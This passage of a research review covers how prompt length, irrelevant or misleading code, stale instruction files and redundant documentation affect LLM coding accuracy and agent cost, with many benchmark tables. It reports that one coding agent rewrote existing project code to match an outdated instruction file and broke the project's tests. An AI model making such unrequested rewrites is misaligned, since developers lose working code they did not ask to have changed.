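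The second prompt removes the essays' length, their content and the distance they created all at once, so the gains do not show which of these caused the losses. Du and colleagues did not test the remedy on HumanEval. The remedy also requires the model to identify the relevant text before it starts the task, and the small open models lost accuracy on RULER when they failed to do so. This step is often difficult in programming, because it may become clear which helper function is needed only after the model has begun to write.

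### "Context rot"

Programmers had complained about long prompts before either study. In June 2025, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) traced the term "context rot" to a comment by the Hacker News user Workaccount2. The user described output quality that falls as the context grows, "especially if it grows with lots of distractions and dead ends", and put the onset at around 100,000 tokens with Gemini 2.5. The term originally covered the effects of both length and bad content.

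Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), published the following month, made the term widely known. Chroma sells search and retrieval software for AI applications, so it benefits if developers decide to select material carefully instead of filling the context window. It did publish its code for others to check. The report covers 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none of its tasks involves programming.

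The main experiment extended a common test called needle in a haystack, in which the model has to find one planted sentence in a long document. Chroma varied how closely the wording of the question matched the planted sentence, at eight prompt lengths and eleven positions. In short prompts, models did well even when the match was loose. They did worse as the prompts grew, especially with loose matches. The position of the sentence made no notable difference. Because the question and the sentence stayed the same while irrelevant text was added, Chroma concluded that input size was the main cause of the decline.

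Chroma's experiments don't fully isolate the effect of length. Chroma deliberately wrote the planted sentences to fit the main topic of the surrounding documents, so a longer document also contained more text on the same subject. In another experiment, all 18 models did better when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the surrounding document, which length can't explain because shuffling changed neither the length nor the topic.

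Chroma also compared short and long versions of 306 questions about past conversations. The short version held only the relevant passages, about 300 tokens on average, and the long version held the full history of about 113,000. Every model did better on the short version, and reasoning before answering narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Much of the gap for the Claude models arose because they declined to commit to an answer. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, answered that the dates it needed were missing, although the history contained them. This comparison reflects how people use chat assistants, but the long version adds a search problem and some misleading passages as well as length.

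In a final task, the models had to copy a sequence of up to 10,000 repeated words with one different word in it, and they made more mistakes as the sequence grew. Because the output got longer along with the prompt, the models also had more chances to make mistakes.

### Unrelated text before the request

A cleaner test for present-day coding tools puts ordinary, plainly irrelevant text before the whole request. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) did this with Shakespeare's plays, labelled as old data, for models that reason at length before they answer. On 1,055 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, accuracy fell from 87% to 85% for Qwen3.5-27B, with prompts capped at 32,000 tokens, and from 89% to 88% for gpt-oss-120b, with prompts capped at 28,000. The standard error of such a difference is about 1.5 points, so either fall could be due to chance.

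The results on hard mathematics were worse. With 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare before each of 400 olympiad-level problems, gpt-oss-120b fell from 73.8% to 64.0%, a drop of about three standard errors, and Qwen3.5-27B fell from 74.5% to 67.8%. Gemini 3 Flash Preview lost only 2.5 points. When Rodionov and colleagues replaced the plays with mathematical lemmas and proofs, the first two models scored almost the same as they had with Shakespeare. The subject of the filler therefore mattered little, as one would expect if length were responsible. The models also produced much shorter reasoning with the longer prompts.

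In repeated runs on 30 of the problems, the loss occurred mainly on those of medium and high difficulty. This may explain the small effect on LiveCodeBench, where both models already solved almost nine problems in ten. The loss could be larger on a harder set of programming tasks.

The effect is hard to detect on easy problems. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a GSM8K problem after up to 64,000 tokens of other mathematics problems and their solutions. Every model, including the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, scored between 86% and 100% at every length. Fifty problems per condition are too few to reliably detect a loss of a few points, but enough to detect one as large as those Du and colleagues found.

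Some recent models lose accuracy even at modest prompt lengths. *General Decision Models* (2026) tests DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 on BABILong and NoLiMa, two benchmarks that hide facts in unrelated text, and reports falling accuracy between 4,000 and 16,000 tokens. The model must first find the facts, so the losses may come from retrieval.

### Very long prompts of code

*LongCodeBench* provides the best-known measurements on code at extreme length. Rando, Kyuragi and colleagues (2025), in *LongCodeBench*, collected 600 real bug reports and gave models the files that the correct fix had changed, together with randomly chosen files from the same repository, up to a million tokens in all. The share of bugs fixed, in percent, fell for the strongest models:

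| Model | 32,000 tokens | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 | 512,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29 | 19 | 15 | 3 | not tested | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23 | 25 | 22 | 24 | 12 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 11 | 6 | 5 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet got steadily worse as prompts grew longer, while the performance of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a newer model, stayed level up to 256,000 tokens. But each column uses a different set of 100 bugs, and the longer prompts come from larger collections of files, so some of the decline may be due to harder bugs. The random files can also contain functions that resemble the faulty one, so the test measures the effect of competing content as well as length.

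Rando and colleagues also wrote 443 multiple-choice questions about whole repositories. GPT-4.1 scored 72.6% on them at 32,000 tokens and 80.0% at a million. Qwen2.5-14B did well up to 512,000 tokens, where it scored 70.2%, and then dropped to 40.0%. The questions also change with length, so neither the rise nor the fall shows the effect of length alone.

Other tests of code understanding have the same difficulty. On LongCodeU, a 2025 benchmark described in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, nine models that accepted at least 128,000 tokens declined substantially beyond 32,000, with the worst results on relationships between parts of a program. *RepoReasoner* (2026) compares 10,000 and 30,000 tokens of retrieved code on a task where the model predicts a program's output. With the longer context, Qwen-2.5-14B's first-attempt accuracy rose from 36.0% to 40.3%, while that of the version trained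 specially for code fell from 40.4% to 37.8%. The longer prompts also hold more of the code the model needs, which may cancel out the effect of length.

The nearest thing to a controlled test of leading models at these lengths comes from *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026). The models solved puzzles from ARC-AGI, which show a few coloured grids before and after a change, by writing a Python program that performs the change. The experimenters padded the prompt with other puzzles, using 50 test problems and ten runs per condition:

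| Model | Padding | Shorter prompt | Longer prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | puzzles without solutions | 99,000 tokens | 791,000 tokens | 44.2% → 42.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | puzzles without solutions | 99,000 tokens | 791,000 tokens | 28.2% → 24.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | puzzles with solutions | 251,000 tokens | 733,000 tokens | 61.0% → 59.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | puzzles with solutions | 251,000 tokens | 733,000 tokens | 43.4% → 41.2% |
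| Claude Opus 5 | puzzles with solutions | 251,000 tokens | 733,000 tokens | 87.6% → 86.0% |

None of the five drops is statistically significant on its own. But if length had no effect and the comparisons were independent, all five would be drops only about one time in 32. A loss of around two points is a reasonable estimate.

The shorter prompts were already very long, so the experiment does not measure how much the first 99,000 tokens reduced accuracy. In another experiment in the same paper, GPT-5.4 solved 38.6% of the puzzles with no added material, ten percentage points more than with 99,000 tokens of unsolved puzzles. Most of the drop in accuracy might therefore occur within the first 99,000 tokens, though the two experiments may have used different settings.

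Two further results suggest that the difficulty of the work matters more than the size of the prompt. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) holds its synthetic prompts at 128,000 tokens. GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 did well on several of the simpler tasks, but their scores fell sharply on harder ones. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), agents failed more often on tasks that required more steps. Padding their context lowered their success rate overall but did not make it fall faster with each doubling of the steps. Cutting the context down did make it fall faster. Truncating a prompt can remove information that a later step needs.

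### Where a pure length effect is established

The evidence that length alone lowers accuracy is strongest for small open models from 2024. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B lost accuracy on exam questions when the prompt contained 7,500 or more tokens of whitespace, even when the whole problem appeared in one piece at the end. On code problems arranged the same way, only Llama showed a clear loss, at about 30,000 tokens. Whitespace did far more harm than ordinary text in Liu's comparison, so these results probably overstate the harm from documentation of the same length.

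Among reasoning models from 2025 and 2026, gpt-oss-120b clearly did worse on hard mathematics after 64,000 tokens of unrelated text, and Qwen3.5-27B probably did too. No comparable loss has appeared on programming tasks. The available measurements suggest that leading commercial models lose at most a few points on average when a long prompt becomes much longer. In the nonsense-word experiment by Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, GPT-5.5's average accuracy also hardly changed, although its accuracy on individual questions did. It is still unknown whether neutral text makes these models fail difficult programming tasks, because nobody seems to have run them repeatedly on the same tasks at several prompt lengths, starting from a short one.

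Length alone is a weak explanation for the failures Gu and colleagues saw when prompts combined in-file context with API information. Du and colleagues did not test the models used in that study, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, but they found that the related models GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 lost at most 3.1 points on HumanEval with 30,000 tokens of whitespace.

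## Irrelevant and misleading material

Added text can also do harm through its content. Irrelevant text has no bearing on the task, while a distractor looks relevant and points the model to a wrong answer. Suppose that the currency converter that `invoice_total` must call has recently gained a fourth parameter, the day whose exchange rate applies. A search might add either of these functions to the prompt:

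```python
# Irrelevant: splits a line of a log file
def parse_log_line(line):
    level, message = line.split(": ", 1)
    return level, message

# Misleading: the converter before the change
def convert(amount, source, target):
    return amount * latest_rate(source, target)
```

The parser contains nothing the model could use in `invoice_total`. The old converter has the right name and does nearly the right job, but calling it with three arguments now stops the program with an error.

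Some material is on topic but contains no wrong answer, such as a function that prints an amount with its currency symbol. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) divides context more finely, into golden, counterfactual, related, irrelevant and random. The current converter would be golden, the old one counterfactual and the printing function related. Researchers use the word "distractor" for both counterfactual and related material, so two experiments on distractors may have tested different kinds of material.

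### From arithmetic problems to *Lost in the Noise*

Early evidence came from school arithmetic. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) added irrelevant information to the problems, and the models' accuracy fell sharply. Sampling several solutions and keeping the most common answer helped, as did telling the model to ignore irrelevant information. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) generated similar problems with controlled distractors. Models still chose wrong reasoning steps and made arithmetic errors, though training on strong distractors improved their results.

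In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested seven reasoning models on eleven datasets covering question answering, reasoning, alignment and tool use, but not writing code. They ran each question with no added text, with a random document, with a random chat history, and with a "hard negative", a text that a language model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it. Most hard negatives are therefore closer to the printing function than to the old converter. The table gives the fall in each model's average score, as a percentage of its score with no added text.

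| Model | Random document | Random chat | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.0 | 19.6 | 38.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.6 | 19.3 | 35.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.3 | 17.9 | 34.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15.1 | 23.8 | 30.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 15.2 | 16.1 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.6 | 20.4 | 43.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 64.2 | 29.2 | 80.6 |

Hard negatives did the most harm to every model, but the averages exaggerate the losses. Lee and colleagues used the harmonic mean, which one very low score can pull down. The 80.6% loss in the last row comes largely from one tool-use task, where the score fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The ordinary average of that model's eleven scores fell from 48.5 to 26.8, a loss of 45%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's loss is 29% by the ordinary average and 38% by the harmonic mean.

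Lee and colleagues then compared four remedies on three open models:

- Prompting asked the model to find the relevant parts of the supplied text and reason from them.
- Context engineering used automatic methods that rewrite the prompt or keep notes in an external memory.
- Supervised fine-tuning trained the model on example answers to noisy questions.
- Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for correct answers. In a second version, it also earned a reward for quoting or paraphrasing the helpful passage while it reasoned.

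These are the average scores with hard negatives for the remedies other than context engineering:

| Model | No remedy | Prompting | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | With the extra reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 25.0 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.3 | 14.4 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 41.6 | 42.2 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

Prompting made little difference to the two Qwen models, and fine-tuning made both much worse. Context engineering brought limited gains because it removed only part of the noise and sometimes discarded information the task needed. Reinforcement learning did best, but it raised the largest model's score by less than three points even with the extra reward. Lee and colleagues used the same procedure to produce the hard negatives for training and testing, so some of the gain may come from the models'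 familiarity with that style of text.

### False comments in programs

Two studies tested how misleading text inside code affects output prediction, in which the model reads a program and states what it returns for a given input. In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models, mostly from 2024, on 1,279 such questions. One version added code that never affects the result, such as branches that never run and functions that nothing calls. Another added comments that contradict what the program does. When the models answered without reasoning first, the irrelevant code lowered their accuracy by 6.5 percentage points on average, and the false comments lowered it by 13.5.

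This is the most direct comparison of irrelevant and misleading material in code, but some of the useless code declared global variables with the same names as the program's local variables, which could itself mislead a model.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TREAT*, repeated the test on 16 models, including newer ones. They report in their discussion that misleading comments caused the largest drop, 20.0%. But the results for the individual models average a 16.0% drop, slightly less than the 16.5% for false messages in print statements. Both figures are relative to the score on the unchanged programs. Renaming variables, rewriting conditions and adding useless code together caused a drop of 9.5%.

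The seven models that reasoned before answering withstood the false comments much better, losing 7.4% on average, while the nine that answered directly lost 22.7%. Among the reasoning models, GPT-5 lost nothing and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.5%, but o4-mini lost 13.6% and Qwen3-235B 27.6%. The reasoning models had solved between 95% and 100% of the unchanged programs, so harder programs might expose larger losses. Lam and colleagues also found that reasoning models used two to three times as many reasoning tokens to resolve the contradictions.

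Irrelevant code seems to do less harm when it is not part of the program in question. *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (2026) inserted an unrelated snippet into 32,000 to 128,000 tokens of Java or COBOL and tested models with questions about the rest. Most of the open models stayed fairly stable, with slight weaknesses at 128,000 tokens. Similarly, Rodionov and colleagues measured a loss of only one or two points when they put Shakespeare before programming problems.

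### Outdated functions and instructions

Weng and colleagues collected 17 helper functions whose parameters had changed from one commit to the next in five Python projects. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and GPT-4.1 mini then had to complete code that calls the helper, with no information in the prompt about whether a retrieved version was current.

Given only the current version of the function, Qwen wrote a correct call in all 17 cases and GPT-4.1 mini in 15. Given only the old version, Qwen wrote a call that fitted the old parameters in 15 cases and GPT-4.1 mini in 13. Of these 28 calls, 22 left out an argument that the current function requires. The faulty call to `chop_cells`, from the text-formatting library rich, had two arguments, but the current function takes three.

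Without retrieved code, the models never called the old version, but each solved only one case, so adding the old snippet alone caused hardly any context-induced failures. The clearest losses came when the prompt contained both versions. Qwen had solved every case when given only the current version, but with both it called the old one in four cases. GPT-4.1 mini did so in five, at least three of which it had solved before.

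The sample is small, and Weng and colleagues checked the form of the calls without running the programs. In their pilot tests, strong models often ignored distractors when the request named the intended function or library version, which suggests that the effect has limits.

Newer models can still follow outdated text when it is given as an instruction. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file prescribed one convention and the existing code followed another, such as `print` in the file and `logging` in the code. Two coding agents, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI running GPT-6 Sol, then added a feature to each project. They followed the file in 90.1% of their choices.

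Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those. Xu and Wu then added one sentence to the user's instructions, telling the agent to follow the existing code where it disagreed with the documentation. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and every run passed its tests.

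They attribute the behaviour to training, in which models learn to rank tool output below instructions. The file reaches the model as an instruction, while the code arrives as the output of a file-reading tool. The agents' choice was not always plainly wrong, because a team may write a convention into its instructions before it converts the old code. The success of the added sentence suggests that the agents could detect the conflict and mainly lacked a rule for settling it.

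An outdated instruction does less damage when the agent soon runs into evidence against it. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) had agents fix bugs with each of three outdated instructions from real projects left as it was, corrected or removed. Across 732 runs, the agents almost always fixed the bug in all three conditions. One instruction gave a test command for a folder that had moved. Agents used that command in 78 of 80 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 made about two extra tool calls per run as a result.

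However, in 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated command, its first check of the fix ran no tests and still looked successful. A wrong description of how the software works may produce no error. *Codified Context* (2026), a practitioner's account, mentions an outdated specification that led an agent to calculate combat damage from fields the project had already replaced.

### Whether more relevant material is safer

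Developers often assume that more relevant snippets are safer to add, which is a good rule when better search finds more of what the model needs. Dai and colleagues tested their trained completion model on 2,139 Java tasks with five retrieved snippets each. When they replaced word matching with an embedding search, the share of exactly correct completions rose from 15.33% to 26.79%.

Fuller documentation also helps when a model's knowledge is outdated. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write examples for 270 recent changes to Python libraries. Of the programs that adopted the change, 42.55% ran correctly when the prompt gave only a short description of it, and 66.36% did when the prompt included the full documentation. Some models kept using the old functions from memory even when the prompt contained correct information.

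Search scores are less useful for filtering out wrong material than irrelevant material, because they measure resemblance, not correctness. In *ExecRetrieval*, Kapoor and Khan (2026) took 939 short Python functions and added up to four faulty copies of each to the searchable collection, each with one small edit. The best of 24 search systems ranked a working function first for 33.1% of the requests, compared with 99.3% without the faulty copies. Picking at random among an original and four faulty copies would succeed 20% of the time.

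The best search system always had a working function among its top ten results. A prompt with ten snippets would therefore contain the right function, but often alongside several broken versions of it. Kapoor and Khan measured only the search, and a language model might notice the faults. They also planted the broken versions, so the results do not show how often real projects contain them.

Evidence that closer wrong material misleads the model itself comes mainly from question answering. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, gave a model a question with one passage that did not contain the answer, and told it to decline in such cases. They defined the passage's distracting effect as the probability that the model answered anyway:

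distracting effect = 1 − P(model declines | question, passage)

Useless passages that a search system ranked higher were more distracting. Adding a second ranking step, which usually improves search, made the useless passages near the top even more distracting. A likely reason is that the features that make a useless passage rank high also mislead the model. More distracting passages also reduced accuracy more when the prompt included the correct passage.

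Lee and colleagues likewise found that accuracy fell as the added text became more similar to the question, and that the models reasoned for longer. By contrast, the models that Rodionov and colleagues tested on programming problems reasoned about a quarter to a third less after unrelated text. This suggests that models spend effort checking similar material. But Lee and colleagues pooled random documents, random chats and hard negatives in this analysis, so the most similar texts probably also differed in kind from the rest.

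The pattern has exceptions. On AIME, a mathematics competition, both Gemini models and gpt-oss-120b scored higher with hard negatives than with random documents. In *CodeCrash*, Lam and colleagues also tested plausible but wrong hints, which lowered the models' scores slightly less on average than obviously false comments did (11.1 points against 13.5). The models differed widely: on the LiveCodeBench programs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 32.1 points with plausible hints and 7.1 with obviously false comments, while Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 12.9 and 34.2.

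For code generation, the evidence is mostly single cases. *MRCoder* (2026) describes one in which the model should have called `get_interval()`. The prompt also contained functions with names such as `third` and `minor_triad`, and competing systems wrote programs that called `intervals.minor_third(note)` instead. No published experiment seems to have tested the same programming task with wrong snippets that resemble the right one to different degrees.

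Both findings can be true at once, because the average effect of a retrieved snippet depends on how often it is right as well as on the harm it does when wrong:

average effect = P(right) × gain − P(wrong) × loss

Suppose a weak search finds the right function 40% of the time, and the right function raises the chance of success by 30 points while a wrong one lowers it by 5. The average effect is a gain of 9 points. A better search might find the right function 70% of the time but make more convincing mistakes, each lowering the chance of success by 20 points. Its average gain would still be larger, at 15 points.

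Adding snippets can lower average performance when the prompt already contains most of what the model needs. If the right snippet then adds only 5 points, the better search causes an average loss of 2.5 points. This would fit the results of Gu and colleagues, who found that similar snippets did little harm when added to a bare request but much more when the prompt already included in-file context.

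## Documentation that repeats what a coding agent can already read

Added text can be correct and relevant and still be useless. Suppose the prompt for `invoice_total` contains the currency converter's code and a paragraph that describes its parameters in English. The paragraph is redundant, meaning that it repeats what the model already knows or can read elsewhere. A coding agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop and lets it search a project, open and edit files, and run tests. Almost any description of the code therefore repeats something the agent could read in the files.

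Agents receive much of this material automatically. *Cortex* (2026), which describes a system for pruning project instruction files, reports that Claude Code reads the main one, usually named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, at the start of every session. An agent can load other rules later, when it opens a file they apply to.

Instruction files contain many facts that an agent could look up. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, checked 41,090 mentions of folders and files in 3,602 instruction files and found that about 95% of the paths existed in the projects. An agent can list the same paths with one command, although a note on what a folder is for may save it some reading. They also checked 184 rules about which parts of a program may import which. These are harder to learn from the code because they often describe the structure a team wants. The code already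 broke 33 of the rules on the day a developer wrote them.

Agents also open instruction files themselves. In *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, Gao and Chen (2026) examined 557 real sessions and found that instruction files accounted for 35.4% of the times agents searched, read or wrote documentation, while API references accounted for 1.3%. The count excludes files that the software loads at the start of a session, so it understates how much of this text agents see.

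### A rule that the code does not contain

*Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* reports experiments on both missing and redundant information. One experiment used three small hand-built codebases. In one codebase, the code decides whether to grant access by scanning a list of rules and returning the first match. The rules were meant to have priorities, with a rule that denies access overriding one that allows it when their priorities are equal, but nothing in the code revealed this. Flash-lite, a small Gemini model, had to add a method that followed the intended behaviour. On each codebase, it failed all three attempts without a description of that behaviour and passed all three when given one.

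That result is close to guaranteed, since the model could not learn the rule from the code. A comparison with OpenWiki, a tool that writes documentation for coding agents, is more informative. OpenWiki's text correctly described the code as processing rules in order and ignoring priority. The model failed all four attempts with that text, as it did with no documentation, but passed all four with the description that stated the intended rule.

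When a description only restated readable code, including a real file of 423 lines, the model passed three out of three attempts with or without the description. Because it passed every attempt without the description, the comparison could have shown harm but not improvement.

### With and without the source file

Restating the code helps when the agent cannot open it. The researchers took eleven tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked part of SWE-bench, removed the source file that needed fixing, and had Gemini 3.5 Flash write the whole file. With only the issue report, it passed an average of 8% of each task's tests. Adding code descriptions written with an ordinary prompt raised this to 21%, and descriptions written with an optimized prompt raised it to 71%.

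An automatic search produced the optimized prompt. One model described a file, another rebuilt the file from the description alone, and the result was scored on the original tests. The search kept prompts that raised this score, with a small penalty for length. The winning prompt requires every import, the exact value of every constant, every function's signature and the logic step by step, so the description nearly duplicates the file.

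The benefit disappeared when the agent could read the source code. The table gives the number of tasks solved with the issue report alone and with the addition of a compact description of about 80 words, a full-length description, or notes retrieved from related past tasks. SWE-ContextBench is a benchmark that supplies such notes, and Django is a web framework.

| Tasks | Model | Tasks compared | Issue alone | Compact description | Full description | Retrieved notes |
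|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' own | Qwen 3.6 | 43 | 14 | not tested | 11 | not tested |
| Researchers' own, Django | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 9 | 8 | 4 | not tested |
| SWE-ContextBench, Django | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29 | 14 | not tested | not tested | 15 |
| SWE-ContextBench, Django | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32 | 15 | 16 | not tested | not tested |
| SWE-ContextBench Lite | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 58 | 33 | 29 | not tested | 30 |

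In the last row, the agent with the compact description failed five tasks that it solved with the issue alone, and solved one that it had failed. If each of these six flips were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time, so the experiment is weak evidence of harm. It is also limited as evidence of no benefit, because detecting an improvement with the same test would have required no losses and at least six gains, or about 10% of the tasks.

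The full descriptions did worst in both rows where they appear. The researchers suggest that a complete description of a file the agent can already read encourages it to rewrite the file when a small edit would do, and that the rewrite sometimes breaks the file. Agents with documentation were also slightly more likely to produce no edit at all. The comparison dropped those tasks, so it may understate the harm.

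### The positive control

An experiment may find no effect because it can't detect one. A positive control checks for this by running the same procedure on something known to work. The researchers used the benchmark's retrieved notes as their control, since its creators had reported them to be helpful. The agent solved 15 of 29 tasks with the notes and 14 with the issue alone, and the researchers took this as confirmation that their procedure could detect a real improvement.

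The compact description also gained one task, 16 against 15, and the researchers rightly called that gain indistinguishable from zero, so the same difference in the other comparison does not confirm much. In the larger test, the retrieved notes solved fewer tasks than the issue alone. The conclusion that redundant documentation does not help therefore depends mainly on the lack of a detectable gain in any setting, and a gain of a few percentage points could have gone undetected.

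### 38 words and 664 words

The researchers also tested whether a longer description is worse when it contains the same facts. Three models, including one with only 4 billion parameters, had to return five configuration values that appeared only in the description. Each scored 0 out of 8 with no description and 8 out of 8 with either a 38-word or a 664-word description.

A harder version used 28 settings, many with similar names, and checked ten of them. The long description at first scored zero because it described the settings without giving their exact names, not because of its length. Once the researchers added the names, still surrounded by filler, it scored as well as the short one.

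These tests show that missing facts matter more than wordiness in a short document, but they are weak evidence about long prompts. A 664-word text is under about a thousand tokens, while Du and colleagues found losses with 7,500 or more tokens of filler. Looking up a value is also much easier than writing a function.

### Instruction files in real projects

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested the files that projects actually use. They collected 138 bug fixes and new features from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written an instruction file. Each agent attempted every task once with no instruction file, once with a file that it had generated using its own recommended command, and once with the developers' file. These are the results, with the average cost per task in dollars:

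| Agent and model | Solved, no file | Solved, model-written | Solved, developer-written | Cost, no file | Cost, model-written | Cost, developer-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% | 1.15 | 1.33 | 1.30 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

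Developer-written files raised the average success rate by 2.4 percentage points, and model-written files lowered it by about 2. Neither change is statistically significant, but the difference of about four points between them is significant (p = 0.038). On 300 SWE-bench tasks from projects that had no developer-written file, model-written files lowered the average success rate by only half a point.

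The increase in cost is much clearer. Model-written files raised the average cost by 20% on SWE-bench and 23% on the new tasks, and developer-written files raised it by about 19%. The agents followed the instructions, so they ran more tests, searched and read more files, and used the tools named in the instructions. They called `uv`, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the instruction file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. Overviews of the codebase did not help them reach the right file sooner. GPT-5.1 mini spent steps finding and rereading instruction files that were already in its prompt.

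Gloaguen and colleagues tested whether redundancy explained the lack of benefit by generating the instruction files and then deleting all other documentation, including the example code. After the deletion, model-written files improved performance by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. This would be expected if the model-written files mostly repeated the deleted documentation.

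The reversal is smaller than it looks because the experiment left out Claude Code, the agent that had lost most with a model-written file, to save money. The other three agents had already gained 0.2 points on average with the documentation in place. Their gain rose to 2.7 points when it was removed, a modest change for 138 tasks attempted once per condition.

Gloaguen and colleagues also found no relationship between the length of an instruction file and success. The developers' files averaged 641 words and the longest had about 2,000, so this result doesn't cover very long prompts either.

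Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, repeated the comparison with newer models on 15 to 17 tasks, three runs each. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 passed 24 of 45 runs with no file and 25 with the project's file in its prompt. Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 30 of 51 runs without the file and 29 with it. The sample was too small to reliably detect any but very large effects. Khatri concluded that the near misses came from mistakes, such as a bug in an otherwise complete optimization, that no fact in an instruction file would have prevented.

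One file did contain a useful warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. On that project, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.44 times per attempt with the file, compared with 3.67 without it, and finished about 23% sooner. The warning did not make the code more likely to be correct, and the time saving is tentative because it is based on only five tasks.

### When the model cannot open the files

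Related code is more useful to a model that cannot search for it. In *PolyCodeEval*, GPT-5.4 wrote 50.1% of 1,891 functions correctly without related code and 55.0% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 40.2% to 51.6%. The related code may not account for all of the gain, because the models wrote a complete file when they had it and only a single function when they didn't.

Retrieval had a larger effect on the full set of 2,324 functions. GPT-5.4 wrote 48.8% correctly from the description and 71.7% with RepoCoder, the retrieval system that had scored below an empty prompt in the experiments of Gu and colleagues. The results by language may help explain the difference:

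| Language | GPT-5.4 alone | With RepoCoder |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 42.5% | 42.1% |
| Java | 33.3% | 65.4% |
| Go | 46.6% | 72.2% |
| C++ | 52.4% | 78.5% |
| JavaScript | 55.0% | 77.3% |

Results in Python did not improve. Across all languages, the share of functions that built successfully rose from 63.5% to 85.4%, and the share that passed every test rose by about as much. Compilers for Java, Go and C++ reject a call with the wrong types or a missing import, so the model probably needed the project's declarations just to get its code to build.

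In the same benchmark, giving Claude Code a repository skeleton with the folders and interfaces but no working code raised the number of projects it completed from 13 to 18 of 58. But the number that built fell from 43 to 36.

### The smallest context that is enough

In *Compressing Code Context for LLM-based Issue Resolution*, Jia, Barr and Mechtaev (2026) measured how much retrieved code a model needs. They call a context sufficient if, together with the issue report and the location of the fault, it lets the model write a patch that passes the tests. A sufficient context is minimal if removing any single piece makes it insufficient.

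Finding such a context takes many trials. The procedure tries different combinations of files and functions until one works. It then removes files, functions and blocks of code in turn, keeping each removal if the model can still generate a working patch. Because the model's output varies, a context counts as sufficient if at least half of the generated patches pass.

Jia and colleagues found sufficient contexts for 3,157 of the 10,000 bugs they sampled. On average, about 4 of the 50 code segments retrieved for a bug were necessary, or 8.4%. The share fell from above 11% in small contexts to below 2% in those with more than 200 segments. These figures describe what one 30-billion-parameter model needed on bugs it could solve. The amount of context needed might be smaller for a stronger model and larger for harder bugs.

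They then trained a small model, SWEzze, to recognize the necessary segments without running any tests, and evaluated it on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The table gives the number solved:

| Model | Issue and fault location only | All retrieved code | Code selected by SWEzze |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 231 | 239 | 261 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 193 | 200 | 210 |
| GPT-5.2 | 262 | 266 | 289 |

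With all of the retrieved code, about 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, models solved only four to eight more tasks than with none of it, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. Cutting the code to about a sixth of its length let them solve another 10 to 23 tasks, although the shorter version contained nothing that the longer one lacked.

Shortening alone does not explain this, since other compression methods often did no better than the full text. In one Django task, the model had to set the maximum length of the username field. It succeeded both without the added code and with all of it. Two other compression methods kept little besides a function that checks whether a form field is hidden. With that context, the model added an unnecessary condition about hidden fields to its patch, and the tests failed.

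### Whether the text supplies something missing

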